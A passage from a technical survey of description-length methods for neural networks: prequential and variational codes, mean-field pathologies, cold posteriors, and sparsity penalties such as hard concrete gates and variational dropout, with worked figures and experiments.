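The total is 6.17 bits, compared with 8 for the uniform code. The receiver works out the model's one parameter, the probability of A, from the labels he has already decoded, so the sender never transmits it.

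Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier used blocks that double in size. On MNIST, the sender encodes the first 8 labels with the uniform code, which takes 26.6 bits. The sender and receiver then train the same network on those 8 examples with the same random seed, and the sender uses its predictions to encode labels 9 to 16. They retrain on the first 16 examples to encode the next block, and so on. The sender encodes the last block, which contains all the remaining labels, using a network trained on the first 32,768 examples.

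This code has no weight term to differentiate. Its length is a sum of losses, each from an intermediate network on labels it hasn't seen yet. The final network's weights don't appear in the sum, so changing them doesn't change the length. The sender also can't use the gradient of a block's loss to train the network that predicts that block, because the receiver doesn't have those labels yet and couldn't repeat the step. The only way to shorten the code is to improve the training procedure, for example with a different architecture or learning rate.

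Large networks also encode the first labels inefficiently. On CIFAR-10, the best network used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels, but its total stayed higher until 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this overhead by letting the sender pick the best of several networks for each block and transmit that choice, which takes very few bits. This cut the CIFAR-10 total from 45,300 to 34,600 bits.

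### What the exact Bayesian code would cost

The rule in the A and B example is what Bayes' rule gives if every probability of A is equally likely beforehand. So 6.17 bits is also the length of the exact Bayesian code, which for a network is

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} = -\log_2 \int P(w)\; p(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, w)\, dw.$$

The variational code is longer than the exact Bayesian code by the KL divergence of Q from the exact posterior. Blier and Ollivier therefore considered three possible reasons why it compressed poorly. Training may not have found the best Q, the best independent Gaussians may still be far from the exact posterior, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be long. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because priors of several widths gave similar results, but they did not determine what was.

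For classical models with d parameters, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all use about ½ d log n to encode the model, where n is the number of examples, so theory predicts no large gap between them. For neural networks, the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2, a result from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such models.

The exact Bayesian code specifies a region of good weights rather than a single point. If a fraction V of the possible weight settings is good enough, the code length for this is about −log V. A setting is good enough if it adds at most about ε = 1/n per example to the code length of the data, since n examples are too few to detect smaller differences. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so specifying the region takes about λ log n. In a classical model with d parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose volume scales as ε^(d/2),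 which gives λ = d/2. A network's weights can move in some directions without changing its predictions, so its good region is larger and λ is smaller.

Urdshals and colleagues proved in 2025 that a two-part code can achieve this. Apart from a constant, its excess over the best possible code is

$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n,$$

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the region. The two sides agree on a grid of functions rather than of weights, and a function gets a shorter codeword if more weight settings produce it. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true source of the data exactly. It also requires knowing the volumes, so for a large network it shows that a short code exists without providing one.

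Independent Gaussians can't always use the extra volume. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs abx, and the best value of ab is 1. All points on the curve b = 1/a predict equally well, so the good settings form a thin strip along that curve. More data makes the strip narrower but not shorter, so λ = ½. With 60,000 examples, the leading term of the exact Bayesian code is ½ log₂ 60,000, or 7.9 bits.

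A mean-field posterior is an ellipse aligned with the axes, but the strip is slanted and curved. For the posterior to stay inside the strip, both weights need a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which doubles the leading term to 15.9 bits. The extra 7.9 bits specify a position along the strip, which does not affect the predictions.

The number of bits a mean-field posterior saves depends on the coordinates. If the best value of ab were 0, the valleys would run along the axes. The posterior could then hold b near zero and leave a free, so the code would need bits for only one weight. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) proves more generally that mean-field posteriors recover the correct λ when the model is in its normal form, where the valleys line up with the coordinates, but nobody knows how to put a large network into that form.

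Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether λ tracks compressibility in real networks. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids. The relationship was nearly linear over long stretches of training, with R² of at least 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints. However, λ and the required precision both rise during training, which would produce a correlation by itself. The estimates of λ are also uncertain because they depend on settings that theory doesn't fix.

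### Paying to switch units off

Mean-field training also tends to leave much of the network with no effect on the output. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with one layer of 50 hidden units to predict Boston house prices. By the end, 39 of the units had no effect. Their output weights were tightly concentrated around zero, and all their incoming weights had returned to the prior.

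Pruning a hidden unit can reduce the weight KL because each unit has 13 incoming weights and a bias, but only one output weight. With a standard Gaussian prior, holding the output weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 2.5 nats to the KL. The incoming weights and bias then no longer affect how well the network fits the data, so they can return to the prior, where their KL is zero. If each had contributed 1 nat, this saves 14 nats. Training prunes the unit whenever doing so reduces the KL by more than it increases the code length of the data.

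An MDL method should shut down units when a smaller network is enough, but Trippe and Turner argue that this isn't why the units shut down here. As units shut down, the predictions got worse even on the training data, while the variational objective kept improving. They also generated data from a network with 50 hidden units and started training from its true weights. Many units still shut down, especially when there were few data points, so bad starting values can't explain the problem. With five data points, a Bayesian posterior should be very uncertain about most output weights, but the trained posterior was concentrated near zero.

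Even a disconnected unit adds to the code length. At 2.5 nats each, the 39 idle units would add about 97 nats. A smaller network avoids this, which may be one reason Blier and Ollivier got their shortest variational codes from small networks.

More flexible posteriors did not reliably help. Trippe and Turner compared Gaussian posteriors with a fixed width, with separately trained widths, and with correlations within each layer. Each family contains the one before it, so its best objective is at least as good under the same prior. On a data set about yachts, however, the average test log-likelihood (higher is better) fell from −0.70 nats with a fixed width to −1.00 with trained widths and −2.26 with correlations. On a data set about concrete, trained widths did slightly better than a fixed width. The correlated version couldn't use the local reparameterisation trick, so noisier gradients may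 explain some of its poor results.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as certain networks get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior, whatever the training data. The predictions of the exact posterior for the same networks still depend on the data.

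Their argument for one hidden layer has three steps.

1. The best posterior never spends more on the weights than it saves on the data. Setting Q equal to the prior costs nothing for the weights and leaves some finite data cost. This cost approaches a fixed value as the network widens, so the most that the weights could save is also limited. The weight KL therefore has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the width M.
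2. A fixed budget has less effect in a wider network. The sum of the squared weight means is at most twice the weight KL. The output is a sum over M hidden units divided by √M, which keeps random networks of any width on the same scale. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, a unit's average output is zero unless its incoming weights have non-zero means. Both layers must therefore draw on the same budget, and the average prediction is at most a constant times KL/√M.
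3. The variance of the predictions also approaches the prior's. With Gaussian noise, the expected data cost depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions. There is then nothing left to gain from the data, and the weight KL itself falls to zero.

The theorem requires an odd activation function, Gaussian noise of fixed size, a standard Gaussian prior and a fixed data set. For some classification losses, Coker and colleagues could prove only that the mean and variance approach the prior's. For ReLU units, which aren't odd, they constructed a data set on which a mean-field network of any width learns something. Wider ReLU networks still fitted worse on every data set Coker and colleagues tried.

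The bounds are also loose. With a weight KL of 100 nats and inputs of typical size, the bound on the average prediction is about 94/√M for M hidden units, or 3.0 for 1,000 units and 0.09 for a million. In an experiment with two training points, at −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero at a width of 1,000, so collapse can occur at much smaller widths than the theorem guarantees. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Blier and Ollivier's networks, because they used ReLU units and classification, but it makes a poor mean-field posterior a plausible cause of their result. The useless solution that Hinton and van Camp found in 1993 may be an early case of the same problem.

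### Charging less for the weights

A simple remedy is to multiply the weight KL by a factor below one. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier examples. Two groups used factors between 1/10 and 1/2, and another used factors from 0.00001 to 0.001. Predictions usually improved. Hinton and van Camp also used a small factor but raised it to one before training ended.

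Huix, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) that in very wide two-layer networks, the data cost and the KL balance only if the KL is rescaled according to the ratio of examples to hidden units. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (October 2026), Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out exactly what rescaling can recover in a simpler network with one hidden layer and no activation function.

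They first proved that the best mean-field solution has at most one active hidden unit, an extreme form of over-pruning. Without rescaling, even that unit becomes inactive once the network is wide enough. To represent a linear function with coefficients w, the network needs weights with non-zero means, and these add at least √(dM)·‖w‖ nats to the KL, where d is the number of inputs and M is the width. This term grows with the width, but the possible reduction in the data's code length doesn't. The factor T on the KL must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√M for the average prediction to move away from zero.

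The variance of the predictions comes from the combined noise of all the hidden units, which stays at its prior level unless T shrinks at least as fast as 1/M. The table gives the limits for very wide networks in the simulated example, which has 40 data points and two inputs.

| Method | Average prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian posterior | 1.026 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, full KL | 0 | 0.50 |
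| Mean-field, T proportional to 1/√M | 1.026 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, T proportional to 1/M | 2.051 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, T shrinking faster than 1/M | 2.051 | 0 |

The two middle schedules also need the right constant factor. Once the variance is right, the average prediction has passed the Bayesian value and reached 2.051, the ordinary least-squares prediction with no prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa proved that no schedule of this type gets both the variance and the average prediction right. Their result concerns the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not find. They leave non-linear and deeper networks for later work.

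Rescaling the KL also means that the objective no longer measures the description length. In the earlier quadratic example, with one weight and a data term of 50(w − 1)² nats, the shortest description takes 2.80 nats. If we multiply the KL by 0.1, training reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.0995 to 0.0316. The expected data term falls from 0.50 to 0.05 nats, and the objective falls to 0.40 nats. But the receiver still needs the full KL of 3.45 nats to decode the weight, so the real description length rises to 3.50 nats.

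Any posterior trained with a reduced KL term still has a valid code length, which we can calculate by counting the KL in full. This length can't be less than the minimum of the full objective for the same prior and family of posteriors. Reducing the KL term can therefore shorten the code in practice only by helping the optimiser avoid a poor solution.

The rescaled objective is a code length only for a different problem, in which every label counts 1/T times. With Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to multiplying the assumed noise variance by T, so using a small T means assuming that the data are much less noisy than in the original model.

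### Cold posteriors

If mean-field posteriors were the only problem, the exact posterior should predict well without this adjustment. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by sampling weights from the posterior with a simulated random process, which doesn't assume the weights are independent Gaussians. They varied a temperature T, where T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior and lower values sharpen it. Lowering T strengthens both the prior and the fit to the data, while reducing the weight on the KL term changes only the balance between them.

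On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network at T = 1 predicted worse than one with ordinary training. Temperatures below 1/10 gave clearly better results, and even T = 0.0001 beat both T = 1 and ordinary training. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1, though they were writing four years before IVON.

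Inaccurate sampling could produce the same pattern, but the simulation was accurate when checked against statistics with known correct values. T = 1 was best on artificial data generated from the prior, which suggests that the prior or the noise model is wrong for real images.

Later studies haven't settled on one cause of the cold posterior effect. One candidate is data curation. People who build image collections often discard images with disputed labels, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the model assumes and should get more weight. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone, and with the prior alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that the conditions that produce the effect are hard to identify. *On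 Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the effect occurs only when the Bayesian posterior underfits.

This is some evidence that the exact Bayesian code is long. That code can send the labels one at a time, as in the A and B example, so its length is the sum of the posterior's losses on each next label. If the posterior predicts poorly at every stage, the code will be long. But Wenzel and colleagues measured predictions only after training on the full data set, so the code's length can't be calculated from their results.

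### Prequential regret and generalisation

Blier and Ollivier suggested that a prequential code contains a description of the network, even though it sends only labels. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network himself. The description of the network should then be whatever is left after subtracting the bits needed for the labels alone. This difference is the regret:

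$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L,$$

where L̂ is the final model's data cost on the labels it was trained on. In the A and B example, the final model gives A a probability of 0.8, so the eight labels would cost 4.58 bits, and the regret is 1.59 bits.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proved a version of this idea. On average over data sets,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; I(w;\text{labels} \mid \text{images}) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{preq}}).$$

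The first term on the right is the information that the final weights hold about the labels. The second measures how far the prequential predictions Q_preq are from the true distribution P of the labels. If training is deterministic, the first term is the entropy of the final weights given the images. If training is random, the receiver recovers the random choices, as in the bits-back argument, so they don't count toward this term.

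This description length assumes that the prior is the distribution of final weights the training algorithm would produce on these images with different labels. Nobody can calculate that distribution for a real network, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to store the network's weights in R bits.

The proof also assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as an observer would when inferring them from the images, the algorithm and the final weights. This fails if the network underfits. It can also fail if the weights identify the labels almost uniquely, which seems likely when millions of weights are stored to many digits. Yang and colleagues can't check the assumption directly.

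The full prequential length satisfies the same inequality without the assumption, because the weights can't hold more information about the labels than the labels contain. The assumption is needed only to subtract L̂, which is small when the network fits its training data almost perfectly.

Yang and colleagues then use the theorem to bound the number of errors on new data. They pool m training examples with n test examples and split the pool at random. The bound is vacuous because their code has to specify the split as well as the weights. Suppose a network is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. A random split would put all the errors in the test set with probability $1/\binom{m+n}{n}$. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than that, so it never excludes this one, however small the regret. Their version for randomised training has the same problem.

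Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths and settings, and compared each network's regret with its generalisation gap, the difference between its test loss and its training loss. The correlation was 0.92, versus 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. The relationship was similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Three of those networks, all badly underfitted, had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length.

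A high correlation is less surprising given how regret is calculated. The prequential length adds up losses on labels the network hasn't yet trained on, and L̂ is the loss on labels it has. Regret is therefore close to a generalisation gap, added up over training sets of increasing size. Regret is useful because it needs no separate test set. But a network gets a short prequential code by predicting unseen labels well, so these results support the claim that generalisation produces compression more than they support the reverse.

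## Penalising the number of non-zero weights

If training sets most of a network's weights to exactly zero, the sender can transmit the rest at full precision and still have a short message. This method uses no noise distributions and leaves no random bits to recover. Many researchers therefore penalise the number of non-zero weights, known as the L0 norm.

### Values and positions

Suppose k of a network's N weights are non-zero, and each value takes b bits. The receiver also has to know which k weights these are. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ possibilities, so the weight cost is about

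$$L(w) \approx k\,b + \log_2\binom{N}{k}.$$

If a network has a million weights and 10,000 are non-zero, storing each value in 32 bits takes 320,000 bits. The positions take about 81,000 more, or 8.1 bits per non-zero weight. This last figure changes slowly with the fraction of non-zero weights, from 4.7 bits at one in ten to 11.4 bits at one in a thousand. At 32 bits per value, the description length is therefore roughly proportional to the number of non-zero weights. If the sender rounds the values to 4 bits each, the positions take about twice as many bits as the values.

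Ordinary file formats store positions less efficiently than an ideal code. Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, compared several compressed versions of LeNet-5, a small image classifier with about 430,000 weights. One method left only 0.7% of the weights, which suggests a file about 143 times smaller, but the file was only 63 times smaller in a standard sparse format. Each remaining weight took about 73 bits. More than half of those bits stored its position, which an ideal code would have stored in about 9.

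Barth and von Petersenn give a theoretical reason for counting weights. A well-chosen prior would shorten the code for the values, but the sender has to describe that prior too, using a second prior, which also needs describing. The chain ends at a prior that needs no description, such as equal probabilities for all the values on a fixed grid, so every non-zero weight takes the same number of bits. This justifies the count as an upper limit, but a better prior can take very few bits to describe. For example, two numbers are enough to specify a Gaussian for a million weights.

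The count also does not reflect any pattern in the weights. A million weights that all equal 0.5 count the same as a million unrelated non-zero weights, although one short instruction can describe the equal ones. Barth and von Petersenn note that their penalty does not account for regularities such as blocks of zeros, symmetries between weights and algorithmic patterns.

### Hard concrete gates

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) makes the count differentiable by multiplying each weight by a random gate. If gate j is open with probability π_j, the expected number of non-zero weights is the sum of the π_j, which is smooth.

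The relaxed gate described earlier gives the data term a gradient, but its value always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it never removes a weight. Louizos and colleagues stretched its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clipped whatever fell outside 0 and 1:

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\phi + \ln u - \ln(1-u)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar s = 1.2\,s - 0.1, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s)).$$

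Here φ is trainable, u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ is 2/3. They called the result a hard concrete gate. The table shows four draws with φ = 0.

| u | s | After stretching | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The probability that a gate is open, meaning not exactly zero, has a simple formula. The gate is open when s exceeds 1/12, which happens when ln u − ln(1 − u) exceeds −φ − τ ln 11. For a uniform u, the probability of this is

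$$P(z \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\phi + \tau \ln 11).$$

The penalty is the sum of these probabilities over all gates, multiplied by a strength λ. The penalty and its gradient can be computed exactly, without sampling. With φ = 0, a gate is open in 83% of draws, made up of 17% where it is fully open (equal to 1) and 66% where it is partly open.

The data term does need sampling. When a draw falls in a clipped region, the data gradient for φ is zero, so only draws that leave the gate partly open give information about whether the weight is useful. As with the earlier relaxed gate, the gradient is unbiased only for the relaxed loss.

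After training, the final gate has no noise and equals 1.2·sigmoid(φ) − 0.1, clipped as before. It is zero when φ is below −2.40. A gate at that boundary was still open in 31% of training draws, so the penalised count of non-zero weights can differ from the final count.

Louizos and colleagues also related their penalty to the variational objective. They started from a spike-and-slab prior, under which a weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a continuous distribution. The weight KL then has one part for whether each gate is open and another for the value of each weight whose gate is open. They assumed that every such value adds the same λ nats, and dropped the part for the gates. Their penalty therefore leaves out the number of nats needed to specify which weights are non-zero, which is what the gate part measures once training has settled which gates are open.

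Their λ was also far smaller than a real code would require. The training loss is an average over the N training examples, and they used λ = 0.1/N on MNIST. Each non-zero weight therefore adds 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits, to the loss summed over all examples, compared with about 8 bits under the classical formula of ½ log₂ N. On CIFAR-10, their best setting added 0.001 nats per non-zero weight.

In the experiments, each gate controlled a whole neuron or image filter, so the positions took few bits to encode and the smaller network ran faster. A fully connected MNIST network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units shrank to 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33 units. This left about a tenth of the original weights, with an error of 1.8%, but required a separate λ for each layer. On CIFAR-10, a large network reached an error of 3.83%, compared with 3.89% for the same network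 with dropout.

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, applied these gates to networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They set the penalty for each open gate to (ln n)/n for n examples, following a classical approximation to description length. However, this penalty counts each curve as one parameter, even though a curve has many coefficients. They found that gates on connections were not enough by themselves, and got compact, accurate models by also letting training choose the network's depth. They cite earlier reports that the gates' gradients can be very noisy in large networks and that the settings are hard to tune.

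### Noise that removes weights

Variational dropout began as an explanation of why dropout works. In one form of dropout, training multiplies each weight θ by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α. The weight then has a Gaussian distribution with mean θ and variance αθ², so α is the noise variance relative to the squared mean. Dropout training adjusts θ only to fit the data. For this to match the variational objective, the weight KL must not depend on θ, and Kingma and colleagues proved that only one prior has this property, the log-uniform prior:

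$$P(w) \propto \frac{1}{|w|}.$$

The log-uniform prior treats every order of magnitude alike, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. Kingma and colleagues point out that floating-point numbers are the ideal format for weights drawn from this prior, and that the KL divergence then penalises the number of significant digits. When the noise is small, making it ten times narrower relative to the weight adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, which is the information in one decimal digit.

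Their cap on the noise width kept α at or below 1. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed this limit and trained a separate α for each weight. The penalty decreases as α grows, but a weight with a very large α would be almost pure noise and would spoil the predictions, so training shrinks the weight's mean and its noise towards zero together. To make the gradients less noisy, they trained the noise width σ separately instead of multiplying θ by noise. They then deleted every weight with ln α above 3, which means that σ was at least about 4.5 times the size of the mean.

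On LeNet-5, this left one weight in 280, with an error of 0.75% compared with 0.80% for the original network. On images with random labels, the method deleted every weight and made a constant prediction. A network that had already memorised the random labels could keep fitting them, even though the empty network scored better on the variational objective, so the optimiser didn't always find the shorter description. Starting from random weights, larger networks lost many weights before they could learn anything useful, as in Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment. Molchanov and colleagues avoided this by starting from a trained network or by introducing the KL term gradually.

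*Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* extended the idea from single weights to neurons. All the weights leaving a neuron share a random scale, and removing the neuron removes them all. The remaining noise widths also show how precisely each layer's weights must be stored. Most layers needed between 5 and 18 bits per weight.

With this method, the LeNet-5 file became 771 times smaller, at an error of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. Removing neurons accounted for a factor of 156. Lower precision raised the factor to 419, and replacing the weights with 32 shared values raised it to 771. These factors compare the sizes of stored networks, so they don't depend on the bits-back argument or on whether the weight KL is a valid code length.

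### A prior with infinite total probability

The log-uniform prior isn't a probability distribution. The area under 1/|w| is the same over every tenfold range, such as 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.01 to 0.1, so the total area is infinite and no constant can scale it to one. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, concluded that neither Bayesian arguments nor the MDL principle can explain why the method removes so many weights. They first raised the objection in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017).

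Codeword lengths correspond to probabilities that sum to at most one, so no code corresponds to this prior. The weight KL is defined only up to an additive constant, and Molchanov and colleagues chose the constant that makes the KL of a deleted weight zero.

The constant is large if we calculate it for a real code. If the sender and receiver restrict the prior to the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, a weight with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero takes about 5.5 bits to encode, however narrow the distribution is. The 430,000 weights of LeNet-5 then take 2.4 million bits, about twelve times the number needed to encode the MNIST labels without a model. Since the constant is the same for every setting of the weights, it doesn't affect the gradient. Training can still remove weights successfully, but its objective doesn't show whether the network compresses the labels.

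Restricting the range doesn't make the Bayesian interpretation valid either. Hron and colleagues showed that, in a model with one weight and one observation, the exact posterior's mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity as the permitted range widens, depending on how fast each end of the range moves. With the unrestricted prior, the posterior has infinite total probability whenever a weight of zero is compatible with the data, which is almost always true for neural networks. There is then no exact posterior for the variational one to approximate.

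Hron and colleagues suggest treating the KL divergence as an ordinary penalty. It depends only on μ²/σ² and always increases with it, so it favours means near zero and noise with a large variance. They also derive an exact formula for its gradient, which can replace the approximations used in the earlier papers. Since the penalty has no Bayesian meaning to preserve, one can multiply it by any constant.

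Others replaced the prior. Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, gave each weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero and fitted its width to that weight. The best prior variance is μ² + σ², and the KL becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This worked almost as well. On LeNet-5, the new prior kept one weight in 132, and the log-uniform prior kept one in 136 under the same conditions. Every prior is now a proper distribution, but each weight has its own fitted width, and the receiver would need all the widths to decode the message. The KL doesn't include the bits needed to send the widths, so it still isn't a complete description length.

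A fixed distribution over the widths solves this problem. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a two-level prior to make the KL finite. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* had already tested one, the horseshoe prior, in which the random scales follow a fixed, proper distribution. The KL includes a term for the scales, so it can be a code length under the bits-back argument. This prior gave the factor of 771, while the log-uniform version of the same method reached 573, so using a proper prior didn't reduce the compression, at least on this network.

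### Penalties without sampling

Barth and von Petersenn compared three ways of penalising the count that need no random draws, in a paper they revised in May 2026. The first replaces the count with a smooth function of the weights:

$$\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\beta |w_i|}\right).$$

Each term is 0 for a weight of zero and close to 1 for a large weight. With β = 5, the value in most of their experiments, a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.39 and a weight of 1 contributes 0.99. The slope is 5 next to zero but 0.03 at a weight of 1, so the penalty pulls small weights strongly towards zero and barely affects large ones. By contrast, the L1 penalty, which is the sum of absolute values, pulls all weights equally strongly.

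That constant force also shrinks the weights the network needs. Their second method, relaxed L1, therefore trains with the L1 penalty, deletes the small weights, then removes the penalty and continues training the remaining weights.

Neither penalty reliably produces exact zeros under gradient descent, so both methods need to delete weights below a threshold. Barth and von Petersenn use binary search to find the largest threshold that keeps the loss of accuracy within a set limit. They also delete weights that no longer affect the output, such as those leading into a neuron whose outgoing weights have all been deleted. They identify these as the weights whose gradient is exactly zero for one random input and target.

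The third method returns to gates, with gate j open with probability γ_j. The lowest expected loss over all these probabilities equals the lowest loss over all fixed settings of the gates, so using probabilities loses nothing in principle. But with n gates, the expected data term is a sum over 2ⁿ settings, which is why Louizos and colleagues estimated it by sampling.

Barth and von Petersenn avoid the sum by giving the network separate weights θ, which don't depend on the gates, and requiring each θ to equal its gated weight wz. They enforce this with a penalty u(θ − wz)². The gate z now appears only inside a square, whose average is exact:

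$$u\,(\theta - w\gamma)^2 + u\,w^2\gamma(1-\gamma).$$

The second term is u times the variance of the gated weight. For a non-zero w, this term is zero only when γ is 0 or 1, so it pushes each γ towards one of those values. Training alternates between adjusting θ, w and γ to lower the total loss and raising u wherever θ and wz differ.

This minimax method did worst of the three. On CIFAR-10, it left one weight in 34 and lost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. The smooth count left one in 82 and relaxed L1 left one in 71, both with slight gains in accuracy. Barth and von Petersenn suspect that the optimisation is the problem, since alternating between lowering and raising the same loss often fails to settle on a good solution. They tried two standard remedies, including one in which each side is updated against the other's average past values, but neither helped. The method still roughly matched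 hard concrete gates on MNIST, where both were well behind the smooth count.

### From a small teacher to Wikipedia

To test whether a shorter description improves predictions, Barth and von Petersenn trained a large "student" network on the outputs of a smaller "teacher" network, with Gaussian noise added. The teacher had two inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 8 units, and one output, for a total of 72 parameters. The student had 25 units in each hidden layer and 751 parameters in total.

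The table gives the total description length at the higher of two noise levels. The total includes the student and the targets of both the training set and an equally large test set. The penalised figure is the shortest that any method achieved.

| Training examples | No penalty, bytes | Best penalty, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,105 | 180 |
| 300 | 4,468 | 1,666 |
| 2,000 | 13,270 | 10,570 |

The saving is between 2,700 and 2,925 bytes in every row. At four bytes each, the student's 751 parameters take 3,004 bytes, so nearly all of the saving comes from deleting weights. With 30 examples, the whole message is shorter than the 288 bytes needed for the teacher's parameters. Encoding the true model would take more bytes than it would save on so little data, so training with the penalty correctly produces a simpler one.

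Test loss improved too, most clearly on small data sets. With moderate amounts of data, it was lowest at an intermediate network size and rose on either side. The best size for prediction was slightly larger than the size with the shortest description, and Barth and von Petersenn know of no complete explanation for this. With 2,000 examples, larger students did better, as one would expect when there is more data to justify the extra weights.

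The larger experiment used English Wikipedia text and a transformer with 308 million parameters, which take up about 1.2 GB. The table gives total description lengths in megabytes.

| Method | 300 MB of text | 1.2 GB of text | 6.2 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two standard compressors | 195 | 802 | 4,010 |
| No penalty, 308 million parameters | 1,270 | 1,410 | 2,060 |
| No penalty, 25 million parameters | 146 | 306 | 1,080 |
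| No penalty, 4 million parameters | 70 | 254 | 1,130 |
| Minimax gates | 94 | 299 | 1,220 |
| Smooth count | 61 | 239 | 973 |
| Relaxed L1 | 61 | 214 | 971 |

On 300 MB of text, the best penalties gave a total description length about 20 times shorter than that of the large network without a penalty. Most of that gain is available by training a smaller network instead. The 4-million-parameter network without a penalty needed 70 MB, and the best penalties saved a further 13%. It was the smallest of the three networks trained without a penalty and had the lowest total, so an even smaller one might have come closer to the penalised result.

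More text makes a larger network worthwhile. Excluding the weights, at four bytes per parameter, the 300 MB of text takes about 38 MB to encode with the large network and 54 MB with the smallest, so an extra 1.2 GB of weights saves only 16 MB. On 6.2 GB of text, the saving grows to about 290 MB. The best network without a penalty is now the one with 25 million parameters, at 1,080 MB, and relaxed L1 beats it by 10%. The advantage of the penalties is therefore similar at both scales. They find a suitable network size without it being chosen in advance, but the penalty strength still has to be chosen.

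Barth and von Petersenn also found that small networks trained without a penalty predicted worse than large ones pruned to the same number of parameters. They suggest that more good solutions are available when training starts with many weights. However, the penalised runs have to train the full 308 million parameters. Every method had to compress the text in separate chunks of 512 bytes, which put the standard compressors at a disadvantage because they work better with long stretches of text.

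### Does prequential coding do worse?

A prequential code is an alternative to penalising the number of weights, because it doesn't send them. Barth and von Petersenn argue that it gives a shorter message only if the network's loss falls quickly, which they say is typically not the case. As evidence they use LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. They estimate its prequential length as 550 GB, from the area under its published loss curve. Sending the final model and the text instead takes 318 GB, of which 131 GB is for the weights, at 16 bits each, and an estimated 187 GB is for the text.

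These figures contain two arithmetic errors, and correcting them reverses the conclusion. The final loss is 1.54 nats per token, or 2.22 bits, so the text takes 389 GB. The figure of 187 GB comes from multiplying by ln 2 instead of dividing by it to convert nats to bits. The area under the fitted curve is about 2,360 billion nats, not the reported 6,349 billion, which comes from reversing the sign of the curve's exponent. With both errors corrected, the prequential code takes about 425 GB and the fixed model about 520 GB.

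A simpler check gives the same answer. The average loss over training is about 1.68 nats per token, only 0.14 above the final loss. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, that difference adds about 36 GB to the prequential code, much less than the 131 GB that the weights add to the fixed-model code. Pruning LLaMA could shorten the fixed-model code, but to match the prequential code it would have to remove about 95 GB of weights without making the predictions worse. Barth and von Petersenn give no prequential lengths for their Wikipedia networks, so their results don't show which code is shorter there. The penalised networks do have the practical advantage of needing less memory to store.

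## Penalising the entropy of rounded weights

A penalty on the number of non-zero weights counts each of them equally, although common values take fewer bits to encode than rare ones. The methods below instead penalise an estimate of the file size that results from rounding the weights to a grid and encoding them according to how often each value occurs.

### From entropy to a file

The entropy H of the rounded weights is the average code length per weight when the code matches the frequencies of the grid values. In the six-weight example from the start, three weights round to 0 and one rounds to each of the other three values, so H is 1.79 bits per weight, or 10.75 bits in total.

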